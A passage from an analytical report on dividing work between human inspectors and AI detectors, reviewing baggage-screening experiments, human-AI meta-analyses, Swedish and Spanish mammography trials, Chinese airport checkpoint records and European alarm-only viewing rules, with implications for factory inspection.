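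Misplaced boxes similarly distracted people in the chocolate experiments, but the AI there was meant to detect the same faults that the people were looking for. With the baggage screeners, a detector built for explosives interfered with the search for knives. A factory that adds a scratch detector to a manual inspection line could therefore make its workers worse at noticing missing screws, even if the software detects scratches well.

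Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every flagged bag to a secondary search, which would give staff another chance to find a knife missed after a miscue. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 34* (2025), written by two of the same researchers, instead advises airports to tell screeners to inspect the whole image after any alarm. This is cheaper, but the experiment gives little reason to rely on it. The screeners already knew that an alarm could be false while a gun or knife lay elsewhere, and those who received miscues still missed more knives.

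Detectors that flag guns and knives as well as explosives might reduce the problem or create new distractions. Such systems are now reaching checkpoints. SecurityWorldMarket's *Smiths receives civil aviation approval for AI baggage screening* (2026) reports a European certification that clears the way for officers to view only flagged images. CASRA's *Experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis* (2025) describes an eye-tracking study of how these systems change where screeners look, but it was published before the results were ready.

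### Simple and graded alarms

A detector can also show the screener how certain each result is. In theory, this helps people decide which alarms to check most carefully. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, compared a simple alarm, which said "Danger" or "Safe", with a graded one that added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases. Eighteen graduate students at Tsinghua University in Beijing looked for forbidden items in simulated subway baggage. The system's advice was right for 70%, 80% or 90% of images, with six students at each level. Every student judged 100 images with each type of alarm.

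With the simple alarm, the students always did better than the system alone, but the gain shrank as the system improved. The middle column follows from the published gains:

| System's reliability | d′ of system alone | d′ of student with simple alarm | Gain over system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.05 | about 1.8 | 70% |
| 80% | 1.68 | about 2.4 | 41% |
| 90% | 2.56 | about 2.8 | 11% |

With the graded alarm at 90% reliability, the students' d′ was 1.87, well below the system's 2.56. Zhou suggests that the extra messages confused the students when simply following the advice would have worked well. Zhou recommends graded alarms for less reliable systems and simple alarms for more reliable ones.

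The performance data support only the second half of that recommendation. At 70% and 80% reliability, the two alarms did not differ significantly. The preference for graded alarms at low reliability rests mainly on interviews and trust ratings, and the differences in those ratings were not significant either.

The gains in the table also compare the students with the machine, not with students working alone, because nobody judged images without the system. Zhou estimates that most participants would have had a d′ of about 2 unaided. If that is right, the system with 70% reliability made them perform slightly worse than they would have alone, despite their 70% gain over the machine.

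Each group had only six people, and Zhou excluded another participant for being less accurate than the system, which favours the finding that people improve on the system's accuracy. Because 30% of the images contained a forbidden item, 79% of the most reliable system's alarms were correct, a far higher share than at a real checkpoint. The pattern of shrinking gains is plausible and agrees with the experiments on airport screeners, but the percentages are a poor basis for a purchasing decision.

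Zhou also tried a mode called "automated decision", the reverse of the airport procedure of that name. It hid the images that the system judged safe, so the system's decision to pass them was final. Zhou left this mode out of the d′ comparison but collected students' opinions of it. Those with the 70% system found it unacceptable, while those with the 90% system rated it highest of the three modes. Yet even the 90% system would hide one in ten forbidden items. People's willingness to hand over the decision is therefore weak evidence that doing so is safe.

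### Time pressure

Queues can make a person's review less useful even if the detector and images stay the same. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, gave 45 novices either five or ten seconds per bag. The participants uncovered each image piece by piece with a mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of it each person searched. In half the trials, an aid indicated whether the bag contained a gun or knife, but not where. It was right 85% of the time and missed only one forbidden item in 30.

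Participants given ten seconds were right 90.4% of the time, and those given five seconds were right 83.7% of the time. The shorter limit raised misses more than false alarms, and misses are the worse error for security. On harmless bags, participants with the shorter limit also searched less of the image before they stopped looking.

The aid did not improve accuracy, which was 88.3% without it and 86.3% with it, probably because participants with enough time were already better than the aid. On a measure similar to d′, participants with ten seconds scored 2.81, the aid alone 2.59 and participants with five seconds 1.96. Those with five seconds would have done better by following the aid more closely, but they showed no sign of doing so.

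This suggests that the best division of labour could change within a day. Even with the same software, a person may deserve the final say at a quiet checkpoint but not at a crowded one. However, the evidence comes only from novices searching through a small window, and professional screeners with a full view of the bag would probably lose less accuracy. A factory should measure reviewers at the speed of the line, since a test without a time limit could make human review look better than it will be.

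### Experience, training and trust

Skilled people gain less from an aid, as Hättenschwiler and colleagues found for complete bombs. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) compared 30 certified screeners with 31 students. Half of each group had an aid for finding guns and knives, and could choose whether it marked the item's position, only gave a warning, or stayed off. The aid raised the students' d′ from 1.15 to 1.49 but barely changed the screeners', from 2.29 to 2.33. The difference between the two groups' gains narrowly missed statistical significance.

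More surprisingly, the screeners followed the aid's alarms more often than the students, 76% of the time against 58%, although both groups reported about equal trust in it. The screeners' rate almost matched the aid's reliability of 75%. This could be probability matching again, but a skilled person who recognises which alarms are right would produce a similar rate. Agreeing with the aid this often gave the screeners no measurable benefit, so agreement is a poor measure of whether an aid is useful.

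Trust ratings are not much better as a measure. In the 2025 experiment on miscues, all three groups rated their trust at about 3 on a seven-point scale, although two of them missed more knives than the third. In the 2022 experiment, trust was not significantly related to how often screeners followed the detector. Surveying inspectors about their trust in a new system will therefore reveal little about whether they catch its errors.

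Training people to recognise the targets has a clearer effect. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 22* (2019) cites a study of 5,717 screeners from more than 70 airports, in which computer-based training greatly improved detection, with most of the gain in the first 50 hours. It also cites a comparison in which training that adapted to each person and used a large image library worked, while a smaller, fixed programme did not. CASRA has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but it fits the experiments above, in which on-screen resolution did best on targets that screeners knew well. Training can't prepare people for every new threat or defect, though, and owners often most want a person involved in those unfamiliar cases.

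Teaching people about the AI itself seems to be harder. In *Knowledge, mental models, and trust regarding AI for baggage screening*, Staufer, Schwaninger and Sterchi (2025) gave 33 screeners either basic or detailed information about a system that detects forbidden items. Those with detailed information scored higher on a test of facts about the system, but they were no better at explaining its right and wrong suggestions on actual X-ray images and did not report more trust. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

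The researchers suggest discussing examples of the AI's decisions with screeners or letting them practise with it. In the 2022 experiment, practice with feedback on 56 images did not prevent the cry-wolf effect, but that is little practice compared with the 50 hours that screeners need to learn the targets. Before relying on such training, an airport or factory should check whether people dismiss fewer true alarms afterwards, because a test of what they know about the AI would not show this.

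## Pooled experiments and a breast-screening trial

In the experiments described so far, adding a person sometimes improved on the AI's results and sometimes worsened them. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, pooled the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone.

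### What the pooled experiments found

To compare scores from very different tasks, the researchers used a measure called Hedges' *g*. Apart from a small correction for sample size, it is

*g* = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores

| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
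| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, decision tasks only | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, creation tasks only | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people alone outperformed the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI outperformed people alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Inspection is a decision task because the inspector chooses from a fixed set of options, whereas creation tasks, such as writing, are open-ended. The gain in creation tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between decision and creation tasks was statistically significant.

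Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered even more. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached only 69%. When classifying photographs of birds, people alone reached 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In over 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so poor judgement about when to trust it would directly lower their joint performance. Counting shared evidence twice, as in the correlation-neglect model, could have the same effect.

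These averages are a reason to test a person's contribution before paying for it, but they don't show what is best for any one plant, because results varied enormously between experiments. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the combination of human and AI. The researchers used the same results to identify whether the human or the AI was better alone, and luck helps decide that when the two are close. A manager has to choose in advance and may choose wrongly. Most experiments also scored overall accuracy, while a plant may accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses, which is the result the radiologists in the heatmap experiment produced. Vaccaro and colleagues say that keeping a person can make sense if it prevents rare but very costly errors.

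### Newer evidence and a reply

*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing advanced AI, points out that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022 and 2023. But the loss does not seem to be disappearing as AI and interfaces improve, because the same team's next analysis found one at least as large. For that analysis, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and code 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. Human-AI combinations again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35, or −0.20 without outlying experiments).

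Only 54 experiments in the new analysis tested the AI alone, the comparison that matters when deciding whether to add a person. The analysis also left out ordinary defect detectors because they are not generative AI. Its most useful result for inspection is that combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the studies differed in other ways too. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments assigned the parts in advance, too few to show a reliable gain.

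In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined all 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and attributed the poor results more to the experiments than to the people. Participants in the typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and were never told whether their answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. The average *g* for human and AI together, compared with the better of the two alone, was 0.30 when participants saw explanations of the AI's output and received feedback, and −0.31 when they saw explanations but received no feedback.

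The positive figure comes from just 24 results, the true effect could be zero, and no study varied feedback while keeping everything else the same. The objection is still serious for anyone applying the meta-analysis to staff who will use a system for years. It also makes an ordinary production line look unpromising, because workers there seldom learn what happened to the parts they passed. A plant could create feedback by slipping in parts with known defects and telling the worker the answer immediately. A short course may not be enough, since the baggage screeners who ignored true alarms had already practised on 56 images with feedback.

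### When overruling the AI pays

A simple calculation shows what a person with the final say has to achieve:

accuracy of the combination − accuracy of the AI = share of cases where the person corrects the AI − share of cases where the person overrules a right answer

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, examined this balance in seven clinical studies. The clinicians first gave their own diagnosis, then saw the AI's and made a final decision. The last two columns below add up the paper's counts:

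| Task | Clinician alone | AI alone | Clinician with AI | AI errors corrected | Right AI answers overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 203 | 249 |
| Heart recordings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 72 | 102 |
| Bleeding risk (endoscopy) | 73% | 83% | 78% | 414 | 702 |
| Bowel inflammation (endoscopy) | 78% | 81% | 80% | 339 | 360 |
| Ulcerative colitis (endoscopy) | 83% | 80% | 84% | 546 | 360 |
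| Colorectal lesions (endoscopy) | 77% | 73% | 80% | 1,199 | 424 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 55 | 25 |

Clinicians and AI together outperformed either alone in the three studies where clinicians were at least as accurate as the AI, but not in the four where the AI was more accurate. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

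Their counts suggest that clinicians in the four failures stuck to their own answers too often, rather than deferring too much to the AI. Clinicians who were right at first kept their answer 85% to 91% of the time after seeing a wrong AI answer, but those who were wrong at first also kept theirs 59% to 84% of the time after seeing a right one. The Siemens workers who saw only a score behaved similarly. Asking people to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's may encourage this, even though it protects their independence.

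All four failures involved a simulated AI, while both studies that used a real one succeeded. A real system's errors may follow patterns that experts can recognise, and simulated errors may lack those patterns.

A fixed rule can also combine the human and AI judgements, so that nobody has to decide which to trust. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study that combined more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases in this way. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI models, because people and AI made different errors. An inspection line would benefit less from combining judgements if the worker and the AI judged the same photograph.

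### Automation bias, and when to show the advice

People can also accept an AI's output too readily. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experimental papers with 19,774 participants. They conclude that explanations often make an AI more acceptable to its users without making their decisions more accurate. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can increase misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. People accepted fewer of the AI's errors when they put more effort into checking its output.

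The review included only papers about automation bias or over-reliance, so it can't show how common over-reliance is compared with stubbornness. A plant should count both kinds of error before choosing a remedy, because the wrong one can do harm: a warning not to trust the AI too much would have made the Siemens workers perform worse.

One way to make people check is to change when they get the advice. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, tested this with eight professionals who mark arousals, brief disruptions of sleep, in overnight recordings. This task is reasonably similar to looking for small defects along a rail or a bridge deck. The professionals worked without AI, with an AI that gave only its answers, or with one that also showed its confidence and the signals it had relied on. They got the AI's help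 either from the start or as a check after they had finished their own marking.

The professionals did better and agreed more with each other with AI than without it. When the AI was used as a final check, the version with explanations gave a median result about 30% better on single events than the version without them. It also took longer, and most participants preferred having help from the start.

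The teams usually did not beat the AI alone at finding single events, but they often beat it at counting the total, which matters more for diagnosis. An accurate total can be easier to achieve, partly because a missed event and a false one cancel out. Such a total is good enough for a bridge owner who wants to know roughly how many cracks a deck has, but not for an inspector deciding which of two castings to scrap. The advantage over unaided experts was also measured against the scoring standard on which the developers had trained the AI, which favours the AI.

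### The Swedish mammography trial

Laboratory studies like these can't show what happens to the cases an inspector misses. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that followed women after screening, so it could show this. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to screening with or without AI.

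Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the scores and, for higher scores, marks on suspicious areas.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of known cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
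| Share of women without cancer correctly passed | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed after a clear screening, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The last row shows interval cancers, which are found before the next screening or within two years. They are the closest measure screening has of missed cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the upper limit falls just within that margin. The trial therefore rules out a large increase in missed cancers but does not establish a decrease.

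The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, while about 82 and 93, respectively, appeared later. The AI group had roughly 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer afterwards, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have surfaced within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that earlier results from the trial showed 44% less reading work. The saving could never exceed half in this design, because a radiologist still read every image. The AI determined how much human attention each mammogram received, but it never cleared a woman by itself. The trial is therefore strong evidence for this kind of triage but provides very little evidence about autonomous operation. Its results also can't separate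 the effect of the triage from that of the marks, and because no group was screened by AI alone, they can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI.

A much larger British trial will also have a person read every image. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes plans to enrol 700,000 women at 30 sites and test AI in place of the second reader.

### Letting AI clear images alone

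In a Spanish study published in March 2026, Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues went further, testing a strategy in which AI declared low-risk mammograms normal and two radiologists read only the rest, with AI support. In *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, Allegretto gives the results for 31,301 women. Compared with ordinary double reading, the strategy cut radiologists' work by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and the share of women recalled for more tests rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, which is one more cancer found for every seven additional recalls.

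The increases in detection and recalls both came from ordinary mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast, both rates stayed about the same. So the effect of the same AI strategy depended on the imaging equipment.

The researchers seem to have applied both strategies to the same women's images, since a difference of one cancer per 1,000 would not have been statistically significant between separate groups of this size. If so, radiologists also read the images that the AI cleared, and could still catch its misses. The study would then be a good measure of what the AI would have decided, but not of what happens when no radiologist reads the images it clears. According to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, Elías-Cabot and colleagues want automatic checks of image quality and continuous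 monitoring of the AI before any clinic lets it clear images on its own.

An overall rise in detection can also hide cancers missed among the cleared images. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* suggests how many there might be, though it covers a different system. In women without earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips, the AI rated 63.9% of mammograms as low risk. Radiologists found 0.6 cancers per 1,000 of these low-risk mammograms, compared with about 8 per 1,000 across all risk levels. Clearing every low-risk image would therefore have removed nearly two thirds of the reading but missed about one in twenty of the cancers that radiologists detected. Given the statistical uncertainty, that loss could be half or twice as large.

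Among women in the same data with an "elevated" score, radiologists found cancer in 13.6% of those with unaltered breasts but only about 5% of those with earlier surgery or a clip. The same score can therefore indicate different risks, and a threshold that suits one group may be wrong for the other. The same problem can arise when a factory starts to inspect repaired parts alongside new ones.

Chest X-rays are another candidate for automatic clearing. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* cites studies in which between 1% and 20% of chest X-rays showed an abnormality. At 1%, high accuracy is little evidence of safety, as the dummy program for solder joints showed. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* adds two problems that better accuracy would not solve: doctors have to agree on what counts as normal, and Britain has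 no framework for deciding who is accountable when the AI makes a mistake.

### What carries over to industry

The Swedish arrangement saves labour only where two people inspect each item, and most factories use one. An owner who worries more about misses than labour costs, such as one responsible for bridges, could still use the trial's rule to decide which images need a second inspector. A factory that wants to reduce work has to let the AI pass some items without human inspection, as in the Spanish study, but there is less evidence for that approach.

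Medical results also depend on local equipment, even though hospital machines are far more standardised than those in factories. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a Google system that did well on 115,973 stored mammograms from five British screening services. When the researchers ran it live at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the data had shifted enough that they had to recalibrate its threshold. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, gives an average AUROC of about 0.89 for such systems, but a predicted range of 0.73 to 0.96 in a new setting. A plant with its own cameras, lamps and products should expect at least as much uncertainty, and should run the AI alongside its inspectors without acting on its output before relying on it.

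Such a silent run would also show whether the worker or the AI is better alone, which was the best guide in the pooled experiments. The answer can change with conditions. If a worker is right 90% of the time and the AI's accuracy falls from 95% to 80% under a new lamp, the worker becomes the more accurate of the two. Even then, the worker may not make up for the AI's errors. *Confirmation bias* cites experiments by Liu and colleagues on three difficult tasks, in which people with AI did no better than the AI alone on cases unlike its training data.

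Follow-up is harder to reproduce in a factory. A woman with a missed cancer usually returns to the health service, and researchers can link her diagnosis to the earlier image. A missed crack in a casting may cause a failure years later at another company, or never. Without that link, a factory that installs a more sensitive detector will see more flaws flagged and may assume that failures have fallen, although the two can differ widely, as they did in the Swedish figures.

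Measuring rare misses takes very large samples, even with follow-up. For an 80% chance of confirming a drop from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, a trial would need about 590,000 cases in each group. The Swedish trial had about 53,000 women in each group, but a busy electronics plant could inspect enough parts within months. If the plant stored each part's image and score under a serial number and matched them with later electrical tests and customer returns, it could measure its misses more precisely than the trial did.

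## Records from an airport checkpoint

The 33,819 bag images used earlier to compare the two one-sided triages come from something close to the silent run suggested for factories. Researchers at an institute of China's Ministry of Public Security and a Beijing technology company ran their own detection model on stored images from the checkpoints of a hub airport. Their paper, *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system*, sorts the bags into seven groups, according to the officer's decision, the AI's decision and an expert's later verdict:

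| Contents of bag | Officer's decision | AI's decision | Bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden item | Reject | Reject | 7,448 |
| Forbidden item | Reject | Clear | 339 |
| Forbidden item | Clear | Reject | 840 |
| Harmless | Reject | Reject | 479 |
| Harmless | Reject | Clear | 745 |
| Harmless | Clear | Reject | 4,473 |
| Harmless | Clear | Clear | 19,495 |

The first three groups add up to 8,627 bags that staff should have rejected, and the other four to 25,192 harmless ones. Adding up the right groups gives the errors for any way of dividing the work:

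| Arrangement | Misses (of 8,627) | False alarms (of 25,192) | Images people view | Bags to search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers alone | 840 (9.7%) | 745 + 479 = 1,224 (4.9%) | 33,819 (100%) | 9,011 |
| AI alone | 339 (3.9%) | 4,473 + 479 = 4,952 (19.7%) | 0 | 13,240 |
| Triage that trusts the AI's "reject" | None recorded | 745 + 4,473 + 479 = 5,697 (22.6%) | 20,579 (60.9%) | 14,324 |
| Triage that trusts the AI's "pass" | 339 + 840 = 1,179 (13.7%) | 479 (1.9%) | 13,240 (39.1%) | 7,927 |

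The AI missed fewer than half as many forbidden items as the officers but raised four times as many false alarms. Some of that difference may come from its lower threshold for rejecting bags, since officers who rejected them as readily as the AI would also have missed fewer items.

The triage in the last row misses more than any other arrangement in the table, but the paper reports a miss rate of only 3.9% for it because of the counting error described earlier. The paper therefore presents this triage as no less safe than the AI alone and recommends it for parcels and for metro stations at rush hour.

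### Items that both missed

The triage that accepts the AI's "reject" has no recorded misses only because the counts leave out forbidden items that both the officer and the AI cleared. The seven groups allow a rough estimate of their number. Among the items that the AI caught, the officers found 7,448 and missed 840. If they did equally well on the items that the AI missed, where they found 339, they overlooked about 38 more (339 × 840 / 7,448). Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. With these 38 items included, the triage would have a miss rate of about 0.4%.

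The true number is probably higher, because the estimate assumes that the officers' errors and the AI's errors are unrelated. Both used the same X-ray images, and a knife seen edge-on is hard for either to recognise. The expert may have checked the 19,495 bags that both cleared and found nothing, but an expert looking at the same images could miss items for the same reason. Finding out would require opening a random sample of those bags.

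### Mostly power banks

About a quarter of the bags contained something forbidden, far higher than the share with weapons or explosives. Of the officers' 9,011 rejections, 82% were for power banks, 9% for cosmetics and most of the rest for liquids, lighters and lithium batteries. Only 144 were for rarer items, including knives, tools, alcohol and mercury.

None of the AI's 13,240 rejections were for these rarer items, so up to 144 of its 339 misses could have been bags containing them. The number may be lower, because the officers may have rejected some of the 144 bags by mistake, and the AI may have flagged others for a power bank. Either way, the AI may have missed nearly every knife despite an overall miss rate of 3.9%, because that rate mainly measures how well it finds power banks.

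This matters more than the overall miss rates when choosing between the two triages. If the AI's "pass" is final, a knife gets through unless something else in the bag sets off an alarm, whereas an officer still looks at that bag if only the AI's "reject" is final. The paper warns that making "pass" final may be vulnerable to rare contraband, and it recommends making only "reject" final at airports and borders. An airport could also put such items on a protected list that people check for in every bag, but they would then have to view every image.

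The paper also uses "false alarm rate" for the share of alarms that were wrong, which was 13.6% for the officers and 37.4% for the AI. This share depends on how many bags contain a forbidden item. If only 1% did and the AI was otherwise equally accurate, about 95% of its alarms would be wrong. For an airport that looks only for weapons, the 4.9% and 19.7% in the table above are therefore the better comparison.

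### Time saved at the screen and spent at the search table

According to the paper, officers took 21.2 seconds per image, compared with 8.1 seconds for the triage that relies on the AI's "reject" and 6.0 seconds for the one that relies on its "pass". The officers' figure is the checkpoint's operating time, 11,928 minutes, divided by the number of bags. It includes any time officers spent waiting for the next bag, so it overstates how long they spent looking at images.

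The researchers seem to have calculated the other two figures without timing anyone. For the triage that trusts the AI's "reject", 20,579 images at 21.2 seconds each, plus 56 minutes for the AI, comes within a minute of the reported total of 7,328 minutes. The researchers then divided this total by 54,398, which counts a bag twice if both the AI and an officer judged it. Dividing by the number of bags instead gives 13.0 seconds, and the same correction gives 8.4 seconds for the other triage. The time saved is then 39% and 60% respectively, about the same as the share of images that nobody has to view.

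Compared with having officers view every image, trusting the AI's "reject" decisions saves them from viewing 13,240 images but sends 5,313 more bags to be searched. At 21.2 seconds per image, the saving is about 78 hours, or 53 seconds for each additional search. If a search takes longer than that, this triage needs more labour than having officers view everything. The true break-even time is lower, because officers spend less than 21.2 seconds looking at an image.

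The additional searches would find the 840 items that the officers missed, but officers would also have to search 4,473 more harmless bags, or about five for each item. That is well worth doing if the items are knives but may not be if they are power banks, so the cost rule needs to weight each kind of miss separately.

### Officers who know what the AI decided

The officers never saw the AI's decisions, whereas in a real triage they would know that it had flagged or cleared the bag.

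If officers viewed only the flagged bags, 63% of the bags they saw would contain a forbidden item, compared with 26% of all bags. That might make them more willing to reject bags, and a frame around the item could help them find some of the 840 they had missed. At best, if they confirmed every true alarm, the triage would catch 96.1% of forbidden items, the figure the paper reports. But many screeners in the baggage experiments dismissed true alarms. If the officers dismissed half of them, the triage would catch only 48%.

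The other triage has the opposite problem. Only 339 of the 20,579 bags that the AI cleared, or about one in 61, had a recorded forbidden item. The officers found those 339 when about one bag in four contained something. Under this triage, they would have to find them among images that rarely show anything, knowing that the AI had already cleared each bag. They could easily miss more items than the table shows.

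The records are therefore good evidence of how often officers and the AI make different mistakes, but weak evidence of how either form of triage would perform. An airport could test one form by using it on some of its lanes and opening a random sample of the cleared bags.

### Alarm-only viewing in Europe

In alarm-only viewing, officers see only the images that software has flagged, so no one checks the images it passes. European law has long allowed this in some cases. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) required a screener to view every image of a cabin bag unless "auto clear software" analysed it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) narrowed the exception. Since April 2023, a screener has had to view every image from an ordinary X-ray machine, and software may replace the screener only on machines that also detect explosives.

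The 2023 regulation requires staff to screen a bag again by another method if the machine detects a possible explosive. If the software detects another forbidden item, such as a knife, staff must resolve the alarm "to the satisfaction of the screener", so the screener may dismiss it. Explosives alarms are therefore binding wherever this software is in use, which is consistent with the recommendation from the experiments on baggage screeners.

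Smiths Detection, a British scanner maker, announced in April 2026 that its software had won European certification. The announcement, *Smiths Detection Secures ECAC Certification for AI‑Driven Cabin Baggage Screening*, published by World Border Security Congress, promises "true alarm-only viewing", with far fewer images to review and faster passenger flow. It gives no measurements of either benefit.

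ECAC, the European Civil Aviation Conference, coordinates laboratory tests of security equipment for its member states. ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment* states that this evaluation is neither an approval nor a certification, although the company uses the word "certification". Each country's aviation authority handles both. Equipment that passes the evaluation is automatically eligible for approval in the European Union.

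The list that ECAC (2026) updated in July contains two systems. ECAC added software from the Israeli company SeeTrue, for scanners made by Analogic and Rapiscan, in January and the Smiths system in April. Both meet Standard 1, the lowest of three. The list doesn't include detection or false alarm rates, so an airport can't use it to work out how many knives either system would miss.

The standards also require officers to view some images that the software has cleared, called "random alarms". According to Smiths Detection's *Next major advance in checkpoint security*, each higher standard requires better detection and allows a smaller share of random alarms. Standard 3 will certify alarm-only viewing with 10% random alarms. Standard 1 systems presumably need more, so "true alarm-only viewing" overstates what the April result permits.

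Daniel (2023), in an article on checkpoint technology, describes a long-term goal of having people view only 15% to 20% of images. To meet this goal when officers also check a tenth of the images the software clears, the software can flag only about 6% to 11% of bags. The AI in the Chinese records flagged 39%, so the goal is realistic only where software looks for a short list of rare items.

Random alarms are a form of audit sampling, and they catch few of the items that the AI misses. In the Chinese records, officers checking a 10% sample of the cleared bags would have seen about 34 of the 339 missed items. Even if they had found all 34, the triage's miss rate would have fallen only from 13.7% to 13.3%. The sample would have given a useful estimate of how often the AI misses power banks, but not weapons, because weapons are too rare to appear in the sample.

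### Fixed equipment and changing rules

European regulators limit variation by tying each result to an exact set of equipment. ECAC's list specifies the scanner model, software version and tray part numbers. A factory could do the same by approving an inspection model only for a particular camera, lamp and fixture, and retesting it when one of them changes.

The software also stays fixed between updates. CASRA's *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023) found that none of the ten suppliers that provided information planned to let their systems learn while in use. CASRA explains that a system learning from daily feedback might learn never to raise an alarm, because nearly every bag is harmless. Continuous learning would also complicate certification. Suppliers instead collect feedback, improve the software and have it recertified where necessary.

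This makes the software slow to adapt to rule changes. Smiths Detection's *APIDS* lists firearms, knives and scissors, axes, grenades, blasting caps, ammunition and blunt objects among the items its system detects. Power banks are not on the list, although some other suppliers include them. If a new rule required an airport with alarm-only viewing to stop power banks, its officers could learn the rule in a morning but would not see most of the bags.

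Officers who view every image also do small jobs that may not be written down. Some scanners can search reliably for explosives only if passengers take laptops and liquids out of their bags, and an officer at the screen can notice a laptop left inside. CASRA points out that airports with such scanners need another way to check for these items before software can clear bags alone. A plant should ask its inspectors what else they look for before it stops having them view images.

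The suppliers that gave figures to CASRA mostly reported detecting more than 80%, and often more than 90%, of each kind of item. Their false alarm rates ranged from almost zero to 10%, with an average below 5%. Each supplier chose its own test items, so the figures are only a rough guide. Some suppliers saw no need to test their software on site after installing it, which is hard to justify if nobody will look at the bags it clears.

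### Where airports use it

Much of the known use of this software is still advisory. Frankfurt Airport introduced the Smiths system on more than 50 scanners in January 2026. Fraport, the airport's operator, says in *AI for Monitoring Aviation Security* that the system helps staff, who analyse the images and make the final decisions. Dharma (2025) reports in *German FPTC approves iCMORE APIDS* that the German federal police's technology centre had already approved the system after testing it against Standard 1 and additional national requirements.

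In the United States, SeeTrue (2026) announced in July that the Transportation Security Administration had certified its software. Airports had installed it in some lanes for pre-approved travellers, first in Indianapolis and then in cities hosting the football World Cup. The software shows its results to an operator there too.

*Beyond the Checkpoint* (2026), from Canada's screening authority, CATSA, reports preliminary tests of alarm-only viewing, in which officers review only images with an alarm, at the authority's own facility. Separately, CATSA has been collecting data at Toronto's main airport to measure detection and false alarms on ordinary passengers' bags. It wants to try alarm-only viewing at an airport next.

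The clearest claim that airports already work this way comes from a supplier. SeeTrue (2026) said in January that airports using its software for alarm-only viewing had seen "immediate gains in throughput and operational efficiency", but it named no airport and gave no figures. An airport considering the change should ask SeeTrue to name one of these airports and to provide that airport's results on hidden test items as well as its queue times.

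Smiths Detection argues that alarm-only screening is already proven, because explosives detectors for checked baggage have worked that way for years. That precedent is relevant to explosives but weaker for knives, which those detectors never had to find because passengers can't reach them in the hold.

### Testing officers with projected threats

Because real weapons are rare, airports use threat image projection to check whether officers would notice one. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, or shows a stored image of a whole bag containing one. The officer doesn't know in advance which images are tests. Afterwards, a message shows that the image was a test, and the system records whether the officer found the item.

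The method is well established. The aviation security rules reproduced by Gibraltar Laws have a chapter on it. The Department for Transport's *Aviation security screening approved equipment list* (2013), which Britain still updates, includes software for the image libraries. Projection also gives officers practice and feedback.

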